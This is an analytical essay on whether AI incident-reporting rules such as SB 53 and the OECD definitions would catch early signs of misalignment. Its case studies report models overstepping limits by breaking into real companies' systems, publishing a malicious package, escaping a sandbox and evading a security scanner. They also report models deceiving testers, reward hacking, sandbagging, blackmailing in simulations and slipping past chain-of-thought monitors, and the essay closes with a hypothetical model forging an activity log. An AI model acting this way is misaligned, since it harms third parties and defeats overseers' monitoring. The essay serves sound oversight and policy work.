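# Whether AI incident reporting can detect early signs of misalignment

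## Incidents, near misses and early signs of misalignment

AI incident reporting means telling an oversight body about an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals have filed similar reports for decades, but the practice is new for AI. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". California and New York require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents".

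Legislators wrote most of these reporting duties with damage in mind, such as a death, a failed power grid or destroyed property. But some of the most worrying behaviour that developers have seen in their models caused no damage. A model may deceive its testers or act outside its task in a way that hurts nobody at the time but suggests that it could hurt somebody later. It is far from clear that reporting duties would reveal such behaviour. Discussing the question first requires some definitions, because the field uses its main terms in conflicting ways.

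### What counts as an incident

The best-known definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, sorted events by whether harm has happened. An AI incident, in their scheme, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

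- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. Hazards include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. The OECD's short explainer of the scheme, *Name it to tame it*, has a section headed "AI incidents start with harm".

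Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries. Their working definition of "incident" includes both harm events and near misses. They use "hazard" for an earlier stage, a condition of the system itself. A hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and a situation can then turn into a near miss or a harm event.

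The same event can count as an incident under one definition and not under another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Because the maintainer refused, the event is a near miss under Wei and Heim's definition, and therefore an incident. The OECD's definitions make it a hazard, so a law that adopted only the OECD's definition of "incident" would not cover it.

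Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Some of the definitions they collected are based on what an event did or could have done, and others on what went wrong in the system. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as unsolved. Its comparison of definitions shows that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts alleged harms and near harms. Another catalogue, AIAAIC, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", which excludes anything a developer saw and kept to itself.

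### Misalignment and its precursors

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering analysis, describes the two standard accounts of how this happens. In outer misalignment, the developer wants X, but X is hard to specify exactly, so training rewards something similar, X′. In inner misalignment, training produces a model that optimises for something else, Y. In both cases, the model behaves during testing as though it pursued X, the developer concludes that it does, and the divergence appears only under conditions that the tests did not cover.

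If tests can pass a misaligned model, stray observations become valuable. A precursor of misalignment is an observed behaviour, harmful or not, that is evidence a model may later cause harm through misalignment. Five kinds come up again and again:

- Deceiving the developer. In one experiment that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to fake agreement with their training aims.
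- Acting outside the assigned task. An independent laboratory found that agents sent to fetch data had begun probing public data providers for security holes when ordinary retrieval failed.
- Gaming a test's scoring, or "reward hacking". A coding model might, for instance, rewrite the checks on its program instead of repairing the program.
- Behaving differently under suspected testing, or "evaluation awareness". A model might keep to the rules in a scenario that looks staged and break them in one that looks real.
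- Resisting correction. In simulated companies, models facing replacement sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information; the experimenters tried 16 models.

None of these proves misalignment. Lemieux and Abouzeid insist on separating evidence of what an agent did from evidence of why it did it. They use words like "believed" or "sought" to describe a model's written reasoning, without claiming that there is a mind behind it. They also note that the public record contains only what people chose to disclose, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is.

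One response to weak evidence is to collect a lot of it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers write up any concerning autonomous behaviour seen during internal use, meaning a company's use of its own model before or apart from public release. The proposed threshold is "deliberately low", so attempts at unauthorised actions and the acquisition of unexpected resources would qualify even if nothing catastrophic followed.

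Precursors only partly overlap with near misses. The agents with the fake identities produced both, since a less careful maintainer would have let the malicious code through. The simulated blackmail was a precursor but not a near miss, because there was no real executive to blackmail and so no harm could have occurred. A law that covered near misses as well as harms would still not cover it. In Wei and Heim's terms, the experiment revealed a hazard, which is a condition of the system. The OECD's definition of a hazard might also cover it, because Perset and Aranda allow for hazards at any stage of a system's life, including training, but someone would still have to judge that real harm could plausibly follow.

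Misalignment differs from both misuse and ordinary malfunction. In misuse, a person directs the system to a harmful end, as when fraudsters used general-purpose AI in a $25.6 million scam that Wei and Heim mention. In an ordinary malfunction, the system fails at its job. A misaligned system may work very well, but towards something nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. No human directed the attack, though humans had built the environment, granted the access and set the tasks.

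The OECD's definition deliberately includes all of these, which is sensible for counting harms but less helpful for spotting warnings. Another event on Wei and Heim's list, in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, could be a simple mistake. It would look more like a precursor if someone had told the system to leave the code alone, or if the system had later misreported what it did. A form that covers only the damage would not record this difference.

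### Learning and accountability

Incident reports can support learning and accountability. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want policymakers and organisations to learn from harms elsewhere in the world so that they can prevent similar ones. Accountability means holding someone responsible for a past harm through penalties or forced corrections.

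Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. Learning requires many candid reports, including reports of trivial events, and people are candid when reporting won't harm them. Accountability requires names, evidence and an authority that can punish. If a voluntary scheme sends reports straight to an agency that levies fines, it will deter people from reporting. Wei and Heim suggest that governments might need several systems, each with a single goal. American aviation already works partly this way, since pilots can report to NASA, which does not regulate airlines.

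Incident reporting can also reduce harm by making firms accountable. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws which found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms became more careful.

A harmless precursor has no victim and little to punish, so learning seems the natural purpose of reporting it. According to Wei and Heim, safety researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not suffer for it. But a developer may still fear reporting, because it cannot know that the event will stay harmless. Suppose it reports in March that a model deceived its testers. If the same model does serious damage in June, the March report is evidence that the company knew of the problem. A scheme built for learning has to take this fear into account even when nobody has yet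 been hurt.

### The stages a finding must pass

People outside the company can learn from a precursor only if several steps succeed. A person or a monitoring program must notice the behaviour, and an engineer must recognise it as significant rather than dismiss it as another glitch. The behaviour must then meet the definition in a reporting rule, the company must report it, and the recipient must analyse the report.

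Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the chance that a precursor surfaces through a legal duty is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(surfaces | occurs) = P(noticed | occurs) × P(recognised | noticed) × P(meets definition | recognised) × P(reported | meets definition) × P(analysed | reported)

Each factor is conditional on success at every earlier stage. The formula leaves out voluntary reports of precursors that don't meet the definition. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They start with 1,000 precursors at a fairly attentive and fairly honest company, under a law that covers one recognised precursor in ten.

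| Stage | Invented probability | Precursors remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.6 | 600 |
| Recognised as significant | 0.7 | 420 |
| Meets the legal definition | 0.1 | 42 |
| Reported | 0.9 | about 38 |
| Analysed | 0.8 | about 30 |

About 3% of precursors surface. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Here that is the law's definition, which covers one precursor in ten, so only 10% would surface even with perfect monitoring, judgement, compliance and analysis. Improving the strong stages therefore makes little difference. Raising compliance from 0.9 to 1 lifts the total from 3.0% to 3.4%, while a definition that covered eight precursors in ten would lift it to 24%. Noticing would then be the weakest stage, and broadening the definition further could not raise the total above 60%.

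Misaligned models may repeat a behaviour, which can give a reporting system more chances to detect it. If each occurrence had an independent 3% chance of surfacing, the chance that at least one of fifty would surface is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%. This calculation depends on the occurrences being independent. An overworked reviewer who misses a behaviour once may catch it later, but a legal definition that excludes a kind of behaviour excludes it every time. If the 0.1 in the table means that one kind of precursor in ten qualifies, then fifty repetitions bring the chance for a kind picked at random to about 10%, and more repetitions would not raise it further.

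The factors also affect one another. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a definition shapes what companies monitor. A better definition may therefore also help companies notice incidents. But if its threshold is too low, the recipient may be overwhelmed with reports of little use and leave the important ones unread.

Measurements of these factors are scarce. Sidhu and colleagues cite one study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure covers faults in running services, and deception is presumably harder to catch than an outage. Detection could also fail most often in the cases that matter most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises the possibility that misaligned agents helping to develop AI inside a company could sabotage the evaluations of the next model, leaving the developer unaware that anything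 was wrong with it.

Some evidence supports viewing incident reporting as a chain in which each step depends on the one before. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed criteria for deciding which events deserve international attention and applied them to ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to a lesser alert and three to no action. The one case labelled as strategic misalignment, by an autonomous agent, led only to the alert. When cases went wrong, they traced the problem to three layers: what data anyone holds, what the definitions cover, and what the triggers require. A gap in an early layer carried through to the later ones. Ten hand-picked cases can't be used to estimate rates, but they do show why rewriting a trigger doesn't help when nobody holds the data it needs.

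### Duties that begin with damage

A harm threshold requires companies to report an event only if it caused a stated kind of damage. For a precursor that did no damage, this sets the third factor in the formula to zero, however alert the company is. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act and California's law both make reporting depend on harm in most cases. The one exception they found in the two laws is a Californian clause on models that use deceptive techniques against their own developer, which applies without confirmed harm.

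Legislators have good reason to start from harm, since companies can evade a vague reporting trigger more easily than they can explain away a death. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, under unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over, denied that the faults were related to safety, and how one of them later issued a voluntary recall for the same faults the regulator had identified. A requirement to report "behaviour suggestive of misalignment" would give a company's lawyers far more room to dispute what must be reported than those rules did.

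The drawback of a harm threshold is that it excludes information about incidents that cause little or no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harm events. Nobody has shown that AI incidents follow the same proportions, but if they are even roughly similar, most of what there is to learn would come from incidents below the threshold.

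Harm can also happen where the developer cannot see it. A company may discover that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but never find out what the thief did with them. A misaligned model might also deceive its developer during training but do no damage until long after release. The clearest warning would then come months before a harm-based reporting duty applied, when hardly anyone outside the company could see it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accordingly puts developers "in the driver's seat" for detection and urges them to write their own protocols for reporting worrying behaviour.

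## How early signs are noticed or missed inside a developer

Developers hold far more evidence about their models than their staff could read. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records in the late summer of 2026, it had about 481 million transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote, what it did and what it received in response. Developers therefore use software for most of the initial screening, and staff review what it flags. Signs of misalignment can appear during training, in evaluations, in internal use and in later searches of old logs, and developers miss different things in each.

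### Training runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Engineers can track the scores, and automated monitors can read the attempts, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts).

Such monitoring is still spreading. In August 2026 OpenAI extended it beyond frontier training runs and high-risk internal deployments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes a multi-stage system that checks every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces and escalates anything worrying. Developers don't always know how good their monitors are. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview to make clear that its staff had tried to defeat only one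 key component of the monitoring system.

Scores alone don't reveal reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real coding environments. An engineer who followed only the score would have seen a model getting better at code, but the model had begun hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either.

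Training can also hide early signs of misalignment. If it penalises a model for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to stop writing it down but still act on it. Developers try to avoid this, but Anthropic has disclosed that it twice accidentally trained models against their chain of thought. One of these incidents affected about 8% of training episodes, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic accidentally trained Claude models against their own reasoning processes*.

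### Evaluations

Before a release, a developer's alignment staff test the model in invented situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and contractors supply more tests. The results are informative only if the model behaves as it would outside the tests.

Anthropic chose not to report the full results of three sets of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, according to the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three sets, the model often wrote that the situation looked like a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real extreme situation. Anthropic also expected that the model often recognised the tests without writing so, and nobody can count those cases by reading the output.

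Evaluation awareness can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A developer who gave the same deception test before and after such a run might see misbehaviour fall without knowing whether the model had improved or had become better at recognising tests.

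Interpretability research offers a partial check because it examines a model's internal activity instead of its text. TechRadar reports that before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals linked to concealment and strategic manipulation that did not always appear in the model's responses. But the output of interpretability tools is hard to interpret, and one tool that Anthropic uses can produce explanations with no basis in what the model computed.

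Testers can miss signs of misalignment because they don't think of the right situation to test. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed in a series of real break-ins. Its staff had never set a hacking exercise that had no solution within bounds and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

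METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or its developer. In its main disagreement with the report, METR (2026) questioned how likely the alignment assessment was to detect misalignment if it was present. At the time, nobody at either organisation knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. That version differed from the released model, so the break-in doesn't prove the assessment wrong, but the assessors would have wanted that evidence.

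### Internal use

Internal use exposes a model to longer and messier work than most tests do. Employees see the results, and monitors watch the sessions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in unusual detail. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff, saw failures that its evaluations had missed, and paused access.

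In one case, OpenAI staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post on GitHub, a public website for code. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour finding a weakness and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

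In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions. The model then got around the scanner with a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, so they missed the purpose of the sequence. The company then built a monitor that tracks a whole session as it develops and can pause it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, though OpenAI published no rate. It judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried without good reason to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. The attempt failed and did no damage, but it still counts as a precursor.

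NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's findings that, during internal pilot use, Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, according to hugobowne's summary in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. A rate of 0.01% would still mean 1,000 cases in ten million completions, and the figures include only what the monitors recognised.

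Sometimes a monitor detects a warning sign but no person sees it. Anthropic let about 50,000 contractors use its models with the filters against biological and chemical weapons turned off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that stopped the filters from blocking exchanges also stopped them from logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer. These filters look for misuse by people, not misalignment, but a monitor for misalignment could fail in the same way.

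### Later searches of old logs

Anthropic found its most serious incidents only when it went back through old records. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar, and a day after that it had found three cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) sets out what happened. The company had searched 141,006 test runs. All three cases came from exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text:

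- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's systems.
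- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its post, and neither had noticed the intrusion. According to the post, neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises, had known that the test machines could access the internet. Members of the US Congress wanted more detail, and in August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) raised the possibility that breaches had gone undetected for months. In a follow-up letter, the office asked again whether anyone had seen unusual activity before 23 July and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs.

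The first search, which relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts, missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across the batch in August while assembling material for METR. It contained the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for traces of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

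This kind of search can find only transcripts that pass its first filter. If a model had lied to a tester inside a sealed environment, the transcript would have contained no web address, so the filter would have excluded it. Using a model as the reviewer is also risky, because some models in simulations described by Anthropic mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards.

Anthropic next looked for milder cases and published them on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data, and getting past limits on the model's own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that all of these had "minimal real-world impact". Some involved government websites. According to PJ Media's *AI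 Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official confirmed that a Claude model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live site. The applications were incomplete, so nobody processed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but the tip went to a spam folder.

The dates below come from Anthropic, US officials and the Philadelphia police. The discovery date for the visa applications is based on a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the newly disclosed incidents in late September, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

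| Event | Happened | Developer found it | Affected party told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | By 10 October 2026 |
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| Breaches of three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 (two reached) | 30 July 2026 |
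| One further visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | By 10 October 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incidents. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and another nine to report it to the police, while the first visa applications went unnoticed for about 13 months. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the time between discovery and reporting.

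OpenAI has also discovered some incidents late, including its models' access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI's agents also interacted in unintended ways with the websites of American agencies, including the Census Bureau, and that outside researchers caught another case.

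These episodes offer some support for incident reporting. Anthropic started looking for evidence of breaches because another company had gone public. Within a day, it found evidence of the first three, which it had held for up to three months.

### A faulty set-up or a misaligned model

A model's odd action may result from the test rather than from the model's aims. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, for example, the prompt told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A model that believed the prompt would conclude that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise, and its task was to break into machines. On this account, the model did what its developer asked but had been given false information. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

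Six weeks later, Anthropic changed its mind about whether a false belief had caused the attacks. If the model attacked because it believed the target wasn't real, correcting that belief should stop the attacks. To test this, Anthropic's researchers returned to points partway through the Mythos 5 transcript, edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, they added signs that the target was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%.

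In another experiment, the researchers tested whether the model could read the evidence correctly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response from the outside systems, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could do harm.

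When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Without a reminder to stay within the task's limits, the model never stopped. A reminder stopped it at once in 90% of cases when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

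The operational explanation fits the other models better, though not completely. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. The internal research model had stopped by itself, which looked reassuring in July, but it carried on in most replays.

These experiments are limited because each replay began partway through a long run, so the model may have been continuing earlier misbehaviour, and because other AI models graded most of the results. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

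Milder cases can be even harder to classify. Before the false police tip, Anthropic had instructed Haiku 4.5 not to create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything with destructive consequences, according to Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. The instructions did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible because it left the name and contact fields blank. It is less clear why, in another case, a model that could not use a broken practice version of a government form found the real website and submitted the form there.

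A company that must classify an event within days will often have only the model's actions and written reasoning to go on. Anthropic had both in July, and it later regretted relying on what Claude had written to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

### What written reasoning reveals

Monitors that read the chain of thought depend on models writing down what they are doing. OpenAI calls the usefulness of this text "monitorability". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that when monitorability declines, the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour.

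GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without monitors detecting it and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage.

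OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which its staff instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. The company also found Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but graders can flag only what they notice, so fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better, that graders missed more, or both.

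Astra uses a looped transformer, an architecture that lets a model do more of its processing without writing it out as text. Several experts outside OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent it set. They worried that other developers might take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### Concealment and clumsy first attempts

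A model that conceals its behaviour well leaves fewer signs, so developers may be most likely to miss misalignment when it is most serious. A lack of flags from monitors is then weak evidence that the model is aligned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer sees a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, and that its monitors never flag an aligned model. If the monitors would catch a clumsy misaligned model 90% of the time, a period without flags should lower the developer's estimate to about 1%. If they would catch a skilled concealer only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

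A model's reasoning has already misled a monitor on a small scale, without any deliberate hiding. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The monitors that read the chain of thought after the event caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. They classified the model's actions as harmless because it had written so often that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

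Optimists reply that skilled concealment is unlikely to appear all at once, because weaker models should try it first and do it badly, giving developers time to react. Anthropic makes a related claim, described in METR (2026), that models trained with its current methods are unlikely in the near future to have dangerous, coherent aims of their own. The incidents of 2026 partly support this optimism. OpenAI's long-running model told its user that it was working around the scanner, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in any of its four break-ins.

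Developers can miss behaviour even when a model doesn't hide it. An early version of Opus 4.6 concealed nothing, but Anthropic still took about seven months to find what it had done. Clumsy attempts are useful warnings only if the developer keeps the logs and someone searches them.

Developers can also notice a warning and underestimate it. Before the break-ins came to light, Anthropic had described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards. For example, Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for user credentials. These were the clumsy early signs that the optimists predict, but Anthropic's pre-release audits didn't reveal how severe the same tendencies could become in Mythos 5.

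It is also unclear how long models will remain bad at hiding their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks that asked them to control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models failed badly. Forkast puts Sol's score for this kind of control at 16.1% and Astra's at 60.9%. Following an instruction about how to reason is much easier than hiding a plan from one's developer, so the scores don't show that Astra conceals anything. But they suggest that the March result could reassure a developer for only about six months.

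## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made California the first American state to require frontier developers to report incidents. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. SB 53 lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require death, injury or destruction. The other covers a model that deceives its developer, and is the only one under which a harmless precursor of misalignment could become reportable.

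### California's four kinds of incident

The law applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Frontier developers of either size must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events:

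- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft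 if a person did it.

These thresholds leave out some serious events. Developers would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. They would probably also not have to report a model that escaped their control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, because the loss-of-control clause covers only death and injury, and the damage is below the $1 billion threshold.

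An earlier draft of the bill covered more incidents. As a concession to opponents, legislators limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence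 Act (TFAIA)* page, but the agency has to review only developers' reports.

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can sue over a missed report. Large frontier developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be liable for failing to follow it. A company that promised in its framework to report more than the law requires would therefore have to keep that promise.

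### The deception clause

The clause on deception has five conditions, and an event must meet all of them.

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques." Forging a log or lying to a supervisor would presumably count, but open disobedience would not. When OpenAI's long-running model worked around a security scanner, it told its user what it was doing, so the incident probably falls outside the clause even though the model defeated a control. Failed deception seems to be covered, because the clause requires only that the model use deception "to subvert" controls, not that it succeed.

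The deception must be **against the developer**, which excludes lies to users, customers and strangers. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, agents invented identities to fool an outside software maintainer, which would not meet this condition. A model that deceived a customer might well deceive its developer too, but the developer would have no duty to report the lie to the customer.

The deception must be meant **to subvert controls or monitoring**. A model that exaggerates how well it did a task deceives its developer, but perhaps only to look successful. Faked test results are harder to classify, because the tests might be part of the developer's controls if staff use them to decide how much freedom to give the model. The model's purpose is also difficult to establish. Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins after six weeks of further work, but California requires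 a report within 15 days.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Without this exception, the companies that tested most thoroughly for deception would have the most to report. Deception that turned up unexpectedly in a coding test or a training run could still count. But the exception rules out experiments like the simulated blackmail, which supply much of the public evidence about deceptive models. Some of those results may still become public, because large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

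The deception must happen "in a manner that demonstrates" **materially increased catastrophic risk**, but SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer that caught its model lying could argue that the monitoring had worked and the risk was no higher than before. A sceptic could answer that one detected lie makes undetected ones more likely. The statute partly supports the sceptic's argument, because it lists evading the developer's control as one of three routes to catastrophe. Even so, the developer would have to connect a particular lie to the possibility of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

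In practice, the developer makes this judgement. When it files a report, it must explain why the event qualifies, but if it decides that an event doesn't qualify, it files nothing. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules about incident reporting only to recognize equivalent federal rules. A court could interpret the clause if the Attorney General sued, but the Attorney General would first have to learn of the event. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law as a whole has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

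### A forged log

Suppose a developer uses its own model to run routine jobs on its computers, with a fixed allowance of computing time. When the model runs short, it uses an employee's credentials to take more, then edits the activity log so that the extra time looks like a scheduled backup. An engineer notices the mismatch three weeks later. Nobody has been hurt, and the model's work is otherwise good.

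The model used deception against its developer. If staff use the log to check what the model does, the forgery also subverted their monitoring. The exception for evaluations doesn't apply, because the model was doing ordinary work at the time. The outcome therefore depends on whether the forgery demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

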